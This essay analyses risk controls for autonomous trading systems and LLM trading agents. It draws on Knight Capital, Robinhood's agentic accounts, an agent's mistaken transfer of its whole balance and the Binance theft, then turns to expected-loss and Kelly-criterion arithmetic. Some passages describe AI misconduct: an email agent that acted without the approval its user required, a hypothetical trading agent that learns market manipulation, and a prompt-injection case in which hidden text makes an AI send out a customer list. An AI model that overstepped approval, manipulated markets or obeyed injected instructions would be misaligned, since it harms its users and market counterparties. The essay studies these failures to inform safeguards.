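# Acceptable risk controls for autonomous AI systems that manage large sums of money

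## Software that trades and moves money on its own

An autonomous financial system is software that decides on and carries out trades or payments without a person approving each one. Banks and trading firms have run such systems for decades. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry's Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) based on discussions with practitioners, reports that many firms now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a recent addition. Since May 2026, the American retail broker Robinhood has let customers connect LLM-based agents to a trading account and leave them to trade.

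What can go wrong depends on how the software makes decisions, how many of them a person still approves, and what happens to an order after the software sends it.

### From decision to execution

To buy 100 shares that cost about $50 each, a trading system sends an order, which is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an asset. A market order trades at the best price available at that moment. A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept, so the trade may be delayed or never happen.

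The order goes first to a broker, a firm licensed to bring customers' orders to the market. The broker checks that the account can pay and chooses where to send the order. It may choose an exchange, which keeps a running list of unfilled buy and sell orders and matches those whose prices meet, or a market maker, a trading firm that offers to buy and sell the same asset throughout the day. A market maker might buy at $49.99 and sell at $50.01. It earns the two-cent gap, called the spread, on each share it buys from one customer and sells to another, but it loses money if the price moves against it before the second trade. Robinhood, a broker that charges no commission on stocks, earns money from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends orders, as The Information explains. The trading firms pay according to the profit they expect, which tends to be highest when a customer's order is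 unlikely to signal a wider move in the price.

After the trade, the buyer has a position, which is the quantity of an asset that a trader holds (long) or owes (short) at a given moment. A trader goes short by selling borrowed shares and has to buy them back later at the market price. The buyer of the 100 shares in the example can lose at most the $5,000 they cost, but the loss on a short position of the same size has no limit because the price can keep rising.

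Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, multiplies gains and losses. A trader who has $10,000, borrows $40,000 and buys $50,000 of stock has a leverage of five. Interest aside, a price move of *x* percent changes the trader's own capital by five times *x* percent. A fall of 10% costs half the capital, and a fall of 20% costs all of it. If the price falls further, selling the stock no longer covers the loan, and the lender loses money unless the trader can repay the rest from other funds.

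At a large firm, software does most of this work before any broker or exchange sees an order. FMSB gives the illustrative case of a market maker that streams currency prices to its clients:

- The system takes in market data, the firm's own positions, and text such as news and analysts' reports. An LLM turns the text into signals about market sentiment.
- Statistical models use the signals to predict prices and client demand. Other models estimate what a trade will cost and compare the firm's positions with its risk appetite, the amount and kind of loss that its board has decided in advance to accept.
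- Trading algorithms then determine how, where and when to trade, and adjust the prices that clients see.
- Pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches the market, hold every trade to limits on position, size and price.

In this design, several steps separate the LLM from the market because it is too slow to be any closer. The pre-trade controls contain no AI, and no person approves individual trades.

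### Fixed rules, trained models and LLM agents

The simplest trading software follows only fixed rules written by a programmer, such as "buy $100 of a certain stock whenever its price drops by 2% in a day." The program can still contain a bug or receive bad data, but anyone who can read the code can work out in advance what it will do with a given input.

A trained statistical model gets its behaviour from data. Its makers choose the data and the quantity to predict, and a fitting procedure sets the model's parameters. FMSB places these models on a spectrum from ordinary regression, which traders have long used, to deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. In trading, these models most often supply one input to a larger system. For example, an algorithm may have to buy a large block of shares at close to the day's volume-weighted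 average price, which is the average price weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. A trained model may forecast how much trading each hour will bring, while fixed rules split the block into small orders and schedule them. A wrong forecast makes the purchase somewhat more expensive. Trained models with more freedom can behave in ways their makers did not expect. FMSB discusses a hypothetical market-making agent, trained by reinforcement learning to get good prices, which learns that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders to trade. The agent would have learned this form of market manipulation without anyone programming it.

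An LLM trading agent is an autonomous financial system whose decisions come from a large language model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies, most of them about such agents and their components, and contrasts these agents with conventional models that only forecast prices or returns. An agent typically runs in a loop. It collects news, prices and charts, retrieves records of its earlier decisions, reasons in text about what to do, turns its conclusion into orders, and uses the result in the next round. The user supplies a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses the steps.

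The example requests in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for customers, vary widely. In one, the customer asks the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. This is the fixed rule described above in ordinary English, except that the model has to determine whether the 2% is measured from yesterday's close or today's high. In another, the customer tells the agent to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The customer doesn't specify the reports, the companies or the amounts.

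Practitioners and regulators differ slightly on where the risk comes from. FMSB attributes it more to the scope and complexity of the task than to the AI technique. Ruppert, writing in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as an executive of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists problems closer to the technology: an agent may act beyond what its user intended, and a long chain of reasoning steps can be hard to trace afterwards. The two accounts are compatible. People use LLM agents because they can give them broad, loosely worded tasks, which leave the most room for misreading.

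### How much a person still approves

Any of these kinds of software can run with more or less human involvement:

- **Advice only.** The software recommends a trade and a person places the order.
- **Approval of each trade.** The software prepares the order and waits for a yes.
- **Approval above a threshold.** Small transactions go through at once and large ones wait.
- **No approval.** The software trades, and people find out from notifications, a screen or the account statement.

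Robinhood's products cover most of this range. An agent that a customer uses for research gives only advice. The agents built into the company's app need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Customers can require approval for every purchase on Robinhood's credit card for agents, or only for purchases above a certain amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*. But Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*, describes the threshold as one for notifications, which arrive after the money has been spent.

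Software is called autonomous here if it can act without human approval, and software that needs approval only above a threshold is autonomous for everything below it. FMSB uses the word more narrowly. It reports that trading systems are not fully autonomous because traders supervise them and can step in. By that standard, an algorithm that sends thousands of orders an hour without anyone approving them is still not fully autonomous, provided that someone is watching. Euromoney's *Foreign exchange*, however, refers to the "fully autonomous trading algos" of the Dutch bank ING. These may be a counterexample to FMSB's finding, or they may be similarly supervised systems that are described more boldly.

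### Deployment at institutions

By late 2026, conventional trading algorithms were used throughout professional markets, but LLM trading agents were rare. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech the Bank of England published on June 30, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, which more categorically reported no fully autonomous AI in any market-facing system. The review largely left out generative AI because, as far as practitioners knew, firms were not using it to trade directly. FMSB's members are market participants with some interest in showing that their existing controls suffice, and the review dates from February, several generations of models ago.

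ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the EU's securities regulator, found a similar pattern. It counted 836 uses of AI, 87% of them purely internal. The most common were drafting, summarising and data processing. Ten uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together less than 2% of the total. Firms described 17% of the uses as agentic and rated 5% as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop". Because the survey counted uses rather than money, it understates the importance of trading, where a single algorithm can move large sums. Even so, the figures give no sign that European firms have handed their trading to agents. AFM's *AI in capital markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator, describes large-scale use of AI trading agents as still to come, and Ruppert lists trade execution agents among the types that American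 brokers are beginning to explore.

Payments are at a similar stage. Breeden said consumers and merchants have so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with people completing the transaction themselves. The Next Web lists Stripe, Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon among the companies that have built ways for an agent to complete the purchase. Unlike a mistaken purchase, where the loss is limited to the price, a mistaken trade leaves a position that keeps gaining or losing value until someone closes it.

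### Robinhood's agentic accounts

The clearest case of LLM agents trading real money is a consumer product from Robinhood, which opened its platform on May 27, 2026 to agents that customers bring themselves (Robinhood, 2026). The customer connects an agent, such as one running on Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. The customer then opens a dedicated agentic account and moves money into it.

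The agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place trades only in the agentic account. Each trade triggers a push notification, and the app shows a live feed of the agent's activity along with its profit or loss. Agents preview orders "when appropriate", but a customer who has told the agent to act without asking gets no chance to confirm them. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, which keeps it from trading further but leaves whatever it has already bought in the account.

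At first, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could place only long stock orders. With no short positions and no borrowing, the design puts a firm ceiling on the loss, namely the balance of the account. The ceiling holds only as long as the agent cannot take on obligations larger than that balance, and the range of assets has grown. Robinhood had added options by July and planned to add crypto. (An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Someone who buys one can lose only what it cost, but someone who sells one can lose far more than they received.)

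On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version for people who have no agent of their own. Robinhood Agents are built into the app, and the customer picks a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another laboratory. The money again sits in a separate account, and by default the customer must approve each trade. The company also plans a feature called Loops, a standing instruction that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the agents would be available to millions of users. The May version was meant for early adopters with technical skill.

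Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, The Information reported, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in all. By September 29 more than 150,000 customers had opened one, and agents were calling Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 calls per account, but looking up a price presumably counts as a call, so the figure is a poor measure of trading. On the company's October 27 earnings call, management put the assets in agentic accounts at more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 per account using the September count, or less if the number of accounts has risen since, and less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform. In July a Robinhood executive told The Information that customers were mostly experimenting.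 Some used the accounts chiefly for research, and others had agents compete with each other or with the customers themselves.

So the typical customer has given an agent access to a modest sum and kept the rest out of its reach. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss if the agent loses the money. A trading firm that runs its software with leverage can lose more than its owners put in, and can do so before anyone has read the first alert. Its lenders, clients and trading counterparties then bear the shortfall. Both the customer and the firm expect to benefit from not approving every trade. When is it reasonable to let such a system run, given what it may lose and who would bear the loss?

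## How a malfunction becomes a large loss

A malfunction is behaviour that a system's operator did not intend and would have stopped if they had seen it in time. A loss does not always involve a malfunction, because trading systems often lose money while working as their owners intended.

Suppose a firm tells an algorithm to buy 10,000 shares and loses money as a result. If the algorithm bought the shares, failed to register the purchase, bought another 10,000 and kept going, it malfunctioned. If it bought only the 10,000 shares and their price then fell, the firm made a bad bet, and someone watching every order would have had no reason to interfere. If the person running the algorithm had secretly set it to buy from an accomplice at an inflated price, the loss is a fraud, because that person intended it. If an outsider stole a password and raised the order to a million shares, the loss came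 from an attack.

Bad data can cause a malfunction even when the program works correctly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight, a large market maker, used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise in October 2011. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still generating prices from the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. This was a malfunction because anyone who had noticed it would have switched the system off. By contrast, a forecast made from the right data that turns out wrong is only a bad bet. The distinction is harder to draw for trained models, because a model may keep trading on a pattern that has disappeared from the market, and two people watching it could disagree about whether to stop it.

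### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Ten months later, a second malfunction cost Knight more than $460 million. At the time, the firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The case is unusually well documented because the SEC investigated it, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that routed Knight's orders to exchanges. For each customer order, known as the parent order, SMARS sent out smaller child orders until the parent order was filled. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, had done this using a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the function once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on,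 if Power Peg was switched on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order had been filled.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading program for retail customers' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Orders for the program carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function SMARS used. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would trigger only the new function.

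Starting on July 27, Knight copied the new code to its servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders to the market. Exchanges filled them, but Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending more. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

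None of these mistakes would have been enough on its own. The unused code had been on the servers for nine years and the misplaced counter for seven. The reused flag would have worked if the technician had copied the new code to all eight servers.

### The arithmetic of the loss

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its gross position, which adds the two together, was $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million on it, about four times the $115 million it had earned in all of 2011.

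Knight's $460 million loss averages roughly $10 million for each minute of the 45-minute malfunction, but the SEC published no minute-by-minute record of the loss. Knight still held the positions when the router stopped, so the total also depended partly on the prices at which it later closed them.

It helps to split the loss into its parts:

loss = positions added per minute × minutes until trading stops × share of their value lost

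For Knight, this comes to about $148 million per minute × 45 minutes × 6.9%, or $460 million. The first number depends on how fast the software can trade and what limits it, and the second on how quickly someone can stop it.

The third number, the 6.9% loss, probably arose because Knight moved prices against itself. A general rise or fall in the market would have cost it little, because its long and short positions nearly cancelled out. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, it did more than half of all the trading and the price moved by over 10%. To close its remaining positions, Knight had to sell shares it had bid up and buy back shares it had pushed down. A smaller position would probably have lost a smaller percentage as well. If so, halving the time it takes to stop the system cuts the loss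 by more than half.

Knight did not have enough capital to absorb the loss. It raised about $400 million from outside investors within days, on terms that gave them most of the company, and merged with a competitor the following year. Some other traders also got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### What failed to stop it

Knight had warnings, limits and people watching, and none of them stopped the router:

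- Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of employees. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.
- A price control kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market at the time. It did not cover orders that came in before the opening for the day's first auction, and the 212 orders were of this kind.
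- The unexplained shares went into a holding account with a gross position limit of $2 million. Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. At the average rate for the morning, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second.
- Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. When trading was heavy, it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures.
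- Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, and the flag now activated it there too.

Senior employees saw the positions piling up when the market opened. But the holding account mixed positions from several sources, and the employees could not quickly tell where these had come from. So "if they had seen it in time" in the definition has to mean that the operator understood what the numbers meant while there was still time to act.

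One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a set limit on profit and loss. SMARS had no similar shutdown, and no check that compared the orders leaving it with the orders coming in. Such a check would have exposed the fault almost at once. After the test-data loss in 2011, Knight had fixed the system involved without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight for breaking its market access rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the unit that investigated, said at the time that brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked.

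### How LLM trading agents fail

An engineer who read the code on Knight's eighth server could have predicted what it would do. Failures by LLM trading agents are harder to predict. An agent can follow a chain of reasoning that looks sensible and then fail at the last step, even if it has carried out that step correctly many times.

On February 22, 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip in crypto tokens to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent everything it held. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the amount at about a quarter of a million dollars, a figure from the agent's own post about the mistake. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent, had given it a wallet with $50,000 a few days earlier. He traced the error step by step in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

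Strangers had created a token named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent had seen this balance but had never saved it to a file. Then the session crashed because a tool name in one of its messages exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The agent software normally prompts the model to save important facts before it compresses a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. The agent's files, including its personality and list of tools, survived, but the new session started without the old conversation.

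Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier messages. From these it recovered its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. A stranger then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

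HODL FM repeats another theory, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.4 million tokens instead of about 52,400. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he had access to the agent's records, and a misplaced decimal point would have matched the entire balance only by coincidence.

The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. Pash puts it at about $450,000, SolanaFloor at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, and both ForkLog and the agent at about $250,000. According to HODL FM, the tokens sold immediately for a little over $40,000. The larger figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but nobody could have sold 5% of the supply at that price. Knight also couldn't unwind its far larger positions at market prices.

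In both cases, a change elsewhere in the system had removed information the software needed. Knight's router no longer had a count of the shares it had already traded, and Pash's agent no longer had a record of the tokens it already held. Neither system checked its outgoing orders or payment against the original request. The agent's transfer was worth several hundred times the intended tip, even on the lowest estimate of its market value. Knight's error took 45 minutes and millions of trades, so someone could in principle have interrupted it, whereas the agent made a single payment that nobody could reverse. For a mistake like the agent's, the time it takes to stop the system hardly matters, and the loss can be as large as the balance the agent is able to send.

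The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the transfer as a malfunction. That fits the definition, although only the amount was wrong, since Pash knew about the bot's gifts to strangers and found them amusing.

He first suspected that someone had tricked the agent, but concluded that nobody had. The stranger's story was probably untrue, but it only prompted the gift and did not affect its size. In other cases, false text alone can cause the damage. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026) describes the best-known method, prompt injection, in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*. In his example, an AI system summarises a business partner's document that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The system mistakes this for an instruction from its user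 and sends the list. A trading agent is exposed to this whenever it reads news, social media or company reports, which is a large part of its job.

False text can mislead an agent without containing a command. For example, a fake headline about a bankruptcy, like those researchers have tested on trading agents, can lead an agent to make a sale that would be reasonable if the news were true. The sale counts as a malfunction if the operator would have recognized the headline as fake and stopped it. If the operator would have believed the headline too, the sale is a bad bet made partly because of someone else's lie.

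Agents can also fail by pursuing a badly stated goal. ForkLog reports that Pash asked his agent to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, though in his own account he told it to be itself and have fun. Taken literally, the first goal is dangerous. Under it, ending up with $60,000 is no better than ending up with nothing, since both fall short, and multiplying money by twenty in a short time usually means risking all of it. An agent that lost everything on long-shot bets would have followed its instructions, but the owner would still call it a malfunction if they had assumed, without saying so, that some of the money should be kept.

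An agent can lose part of a clearly stated instruction while it works. HackerNoon describes a user named Yue who asked an agent, running on the same software as Pash's, to clean up her email inbox but not to act until she told it to. The agent had handled a small test inbox successfully for weeks, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The software then compressed the older part of the conversation into a summary that left out the instruction to wait, and the agent went ahead without her approval. Weeks of testing had not revealed the fault because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. A trading agent told to grow an account but ask before any large purchase could lose the second instruction in the same way.

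### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, taking over one of its AI tools in the process. This is the largest recent loss in this area and the hardest to classify.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes how the attack unfolded, based on the exchange's own report. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company and downloaded malicious code. On October 20 the hackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, using one developer's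 computer and the other's stolen credentials, they ran a script against the service that signs, or authorises, transfers out of Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes and then moved on to other currencies, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

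The definition of a malfunction needs a further condition, that the unwanted behaviour comes from the system's own processing and not simply from someone else operating it. Without this condition, the definition covers the Binance theft, because Binance did not intend the transfers and would have stopped them. With it, the theft counts as an attack, because thieves chose the amounts and destinations, and the signing service worked as designed by authorising requests that came with valid credentials.

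Only the AI tool may have malfunctioned. If the hackers fed it text that made it do something its designers meant it to refuse, as in a prompt injection, it malfunctioned. It worked normally if they instead logged in as the engineer and gave it ordinary commands. Binance's published findings do not establish which happened. Either way, the tool helped the hackers reach other computers and had no part in deciding on payments, so it was not an autonomous financial system. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the use of the victim's AI was the only new element and that no other step needed a model. The case is weak evidence about what happens when AI manages money, but better evidence about what an intruder can reach through an AI tool with wide access inside a company.

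The distinction matters when a firm chooses its precautions. Testing SMARS more thoroughly could have saved Knight, but no amount of testing would have enabled Binance's signing service to recognise a thief with a valid login. As 이 points out, checking who is making a request does not establish that the task is legitimate. Once the money is moving, however, a firm needs much the same controls whatever the cause. Binance moved to suspend withdrawals after an internal alert flagged the large transfers, but this did not block every route out. It had to devise new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations during the theft, much as Knight's engineers had searched for their fault while the router was still trading. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

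## Weighing expected profit against a rare large loss

The usual case for running an autonomous financial system is that it earns more on average than it loses. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A firm should run a system if the profit exceeds the cost of its controls plus the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.
2. Whoever decides to run the system bears the losses.
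3. The firm will survive long enough for good and bad years to average out.
4. The firm knows how likely the loss is and how large it could be.

If all four assumptions hold, a firm only has to do the arithmetic. They are close enough to the truth for small, frequent losses, such as paying a slightly bad price, but much less reliable for tail losses, which are rare but very large compared with ordinary losses. A serious malfunction can easily cause a tail loss.

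### Expected value

A hypothetical firm has a system that earns $40 million a year. Each year, the system has a 1% chance of malfunctioning and losing $1 billion. The firm has $400 million of capital, the amount its owners would have left after it paid its debts. For $5 million a year, the firm can add a control that stops the system before a malfunction costs more than $50 million.

yearly net = profit − cost of the control − (probability of a malfunction × loss)

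- Without the control: 40 − 0 − (0.01 × 1,000) = $30 million
- With the control: 40 − 5 − (0.01 × 50) = $34.5 million

The control cuts the expected loss from $10 million to $0.5 million a year, so it is worth buying at any price up to $9.5 million a year. At $5 million, the expected net saving is $4.5 million a year.

The control will rarely look worth its cost. The system has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a malfunction, in which case the firm will have spent $50 million on a control it never needed. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit sees a certain cost and a 99% chance of no benefit.

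### Losses that fall on other people

Most trading firms have limited liability. Their owners can lose what they have invested, but the firm's creditors have no claim on the owners' other property. If the system in the example loses $1 billion, the owners lose their $400 million, and the other $600 million falls on lenders, clients and trading counterparties. An owner who counts only the owners' losses gets a different answer:

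| | Counting all losses | Counting only the owners' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly net without the control | $30 million | $36 million |
| Yearly net with the control | $34.5 million | $34.5 million |
| Highest price worth paying for the control | $9.5 million | $3.5 million |

The $3.5 million is 1% of the difference between losing $400 million and losing $50 million. At any price between $3.5 million and $9.5 million a year, the control costs the owners more than it saves them but less than it saves everyone combined. At $5 million, it leaves the owners $1.5 million a year worse off.

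Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects the care people take to avoid causing harm. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. In the model, when people must pay for any harm they cause, those who own less take less care, and those who own little enough take none.

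The owners also run systems that should not be run at all. Suppose the system earned only $5 million a year. Counting all losses, it would lose an average of $5 million a year without the control and $0.5 million with it, so the firm should not run it either way. The owners would still expect to gain $1 million a year by running it without the control.

There is good evidence that real firms take more risks when bankruptcy would spare them part of a large loss. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that their own assets could not cover. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared small drillers with large ones before and after the change. If small firms had been taking less care because bankruptcy would limit what they paid, their behavior should have changed the most, and it did. Their violations of water protection rules fell noticeably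 while those of large drillers stayed about the same, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Many small firms also cut production, and the ones with the worst records left the industry.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) extends Shavell's argument to young companies that sell AI legal services and have little money compared with the damage they could do. A start-up that sells trading agents would be in much the same position.

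### Why the owners might buy the control anyway

Unlike people whose water a driller might pollute, most of those who would lose money in a trading firm's collapse chose to do business with the firm, and they can ask for compensation for the risk. If lenders bore the whole $600 million loss and knew about the 1% chance, they would want about $6 million a year in extra interest. That would reduce the owners' net without the control from $36 million to $30 million, so they would buy the control.

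How well lenders and clients discipline a firm depends largely on what they can see. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic theory and concludes that markets discipline firms better when the potential victims are customers than when they are outsiders. But he also reports that the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level. A lender can read a firm's accounts, but can't easily find out whether its shutdown function works. Even Knight's own reviews did not find the gaps in its controls. Lenders also have less reason to check if they expect the government to rescue the firm.

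The owners may also have more to lose than their capital. When a firm fails, they lose the profits it would have earned in later years, an objection to Shavell's model that Trout takes from the economists Evans and Gilpatric. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) call the present value of those profits "franchise value" in *Banks with Something to Lose*. In the example, the owners should buy the control if the franchise value exceeds $150 million:

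0.01 × (400 + 150 − 50) = $5 million

That is about four years of the system's profit. Owners who expect the business to last decades would therefore pay for the control even though it lowers this year's expected net profit, but those who expect competitors to copy the strategy within two years would not.

Demsetz and colleagues found that between 1986 and 1994, American banks with high franchise value held more capital and less risky portfolios. This fits the theory, but good management might produce both high profits and low risk without one causing the other. The theory also predicts that firms in trouble will take less care. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, a firm that worries mainly about failing because of low profits takes even less care than its limited assets would predict.

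Trout mentions a small effect in the other direction. Money that a firm spends on preventing an accident is money its creditors can't collect if one happens, so the creditors in effect pay part of the cost. With a 1% chance of failure, their share is only about 1%. The effect also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, whereas the control in the example makes the accident smaller.

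If none of this is enough, the law can change the owners' incentives. Suppose it required the firm to insure the full $1 billion. A fair premium would be $10 million a year without the control and $0.5 million with it, so the owners would spend $5 million on the control to save $9.5 million. But this works only if the insurer can check that the control exists. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without the control, and the owners, who would have paid up to $3.5 million for it when their own capital was at stake, now have no reason to pay for it at all. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares insurance with a rule that firms must own a certain amount before they may take the risk. In the example, owners with more than $550 million at stake would buy the control without being required to. But such a rule shuts out firms that could easily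 pay the expected loss of $10 million a year but don't have $550 million.

A regulator can also require the control, but it has to know which control to require. Shavell points out that a firm that follows safety rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. In the example, little harm remains because the owners can cover a $50 million loss themselves.

### The chance of ruin

Even owners who bore every loss themselves would have reason to distrust the average. If the yearly chance of a malfunction is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one malfunction in *n* years is

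1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system has a 1% chance of a large loss each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one such loss is 9.6% over ten years and 26% over thirty. A firm running ten such systems with independent risks would face the same 9.6% chance in a single year.

A firm in this position earns $40 million every year until the year it fails, so it never earns the average of $30 million. That is the average across a thousand such firms, about ten of which would fail each year.

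*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) shows that maximizing expected wealth can ruin someone who bets repeatedly. A gambler who wins 60% of the time at even odds maximizes expected wealth by betting everything each round. Expected wealth then grows by 20% per round, reaching 6.2 times the starting sum after ten rounds. But this average comes from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting sum and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. The chance of ruin approaches 100% as the gambler keeps betting this way.

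Kelly asked instead which bet makes money grow fastest in the long run. A gambler who bets a fraction *f* of their money each time multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. If the chance of winning is *w*, the long-run growth rate per bet is

*w* × log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *w*) × log(1 − *f*)

For repeated even-money bets, a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when they bet a fraction *f* = 2*w* − 1 of it each round, where *w* is the probability of winning. For a gambler who wins 60% of the time, the best bet is 20% of their money, which gives a long-run growth rate of about 2% per round.

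As *f* approaches 1, log(1 − *f*) falls towards minus infinity, so no profit can make up for even a tiny chance of losing everything. By this standard, the system in the example is unacceptable without the control, whether it earns $40 million or $400 million. With the control, the firm's $400 million grows to $435 million in a normal year and shrinks to $385 million in a year with a malfunction. If the firm keeps its profits and can expand the business in proportion, its long-run growth is about 8.6% a year.

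The firm could also avoid ruin by running a smaller system. If profit and loss shrink in proportion, cutting the worst loss to $50 million means running the system at a twentieth of its size, where it would earn $2 million a year. Paying $5 million for the control is far better because the firm gives up much less profit.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to Kelly's rule for decades. He argued that maximising the logarithm of wealth, as the rule does, reflects one particular attitude to risk, and that people with other attitudes have no reason to follow it. He also pointed out that the rule doesn't guarantee a good result in any finite time. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts both points and illustrates the second with a simulation in which an investor makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, and sizes them by Kelly's rule. In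 half of the 1,000 runs, $1,000 grew to more than $17,000, but in the worst run it shrank to $18. Investors who bet half as much had a median of about $8,000 and a worst result of $145. Ziemba still defends the rule for investors who use it carefully, and notes that those who follow it without borrowing can't go bankrupt because they never bet everything.

Samuelson's objections mainly concern how much to bet. The case for avoiding ruin needs only the weaker assumption that the firm wants to stay in business, but not everyone with a stake in the firm cares about that equally. A shareholder who owns a small part of a hundred such firms will lose about one of them a year and collect close to the average on the rest. For this shareholder, the control still wastes $1.5 million per firm. Employees and managers have more reason to care whether their firm survives, because each depends on a single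 firm for a job.

Kelly described a case in which betting everything is right. A gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, since losing it doesn't reduce next week's allowance. A Robinhood customer with a small agentic account is in a similar position. A company can limit its losses in a similar way by putting its system in a subsidiary with its own capital, but if the subsidiary can borrow, its lenders bear any losses beyond that capital.

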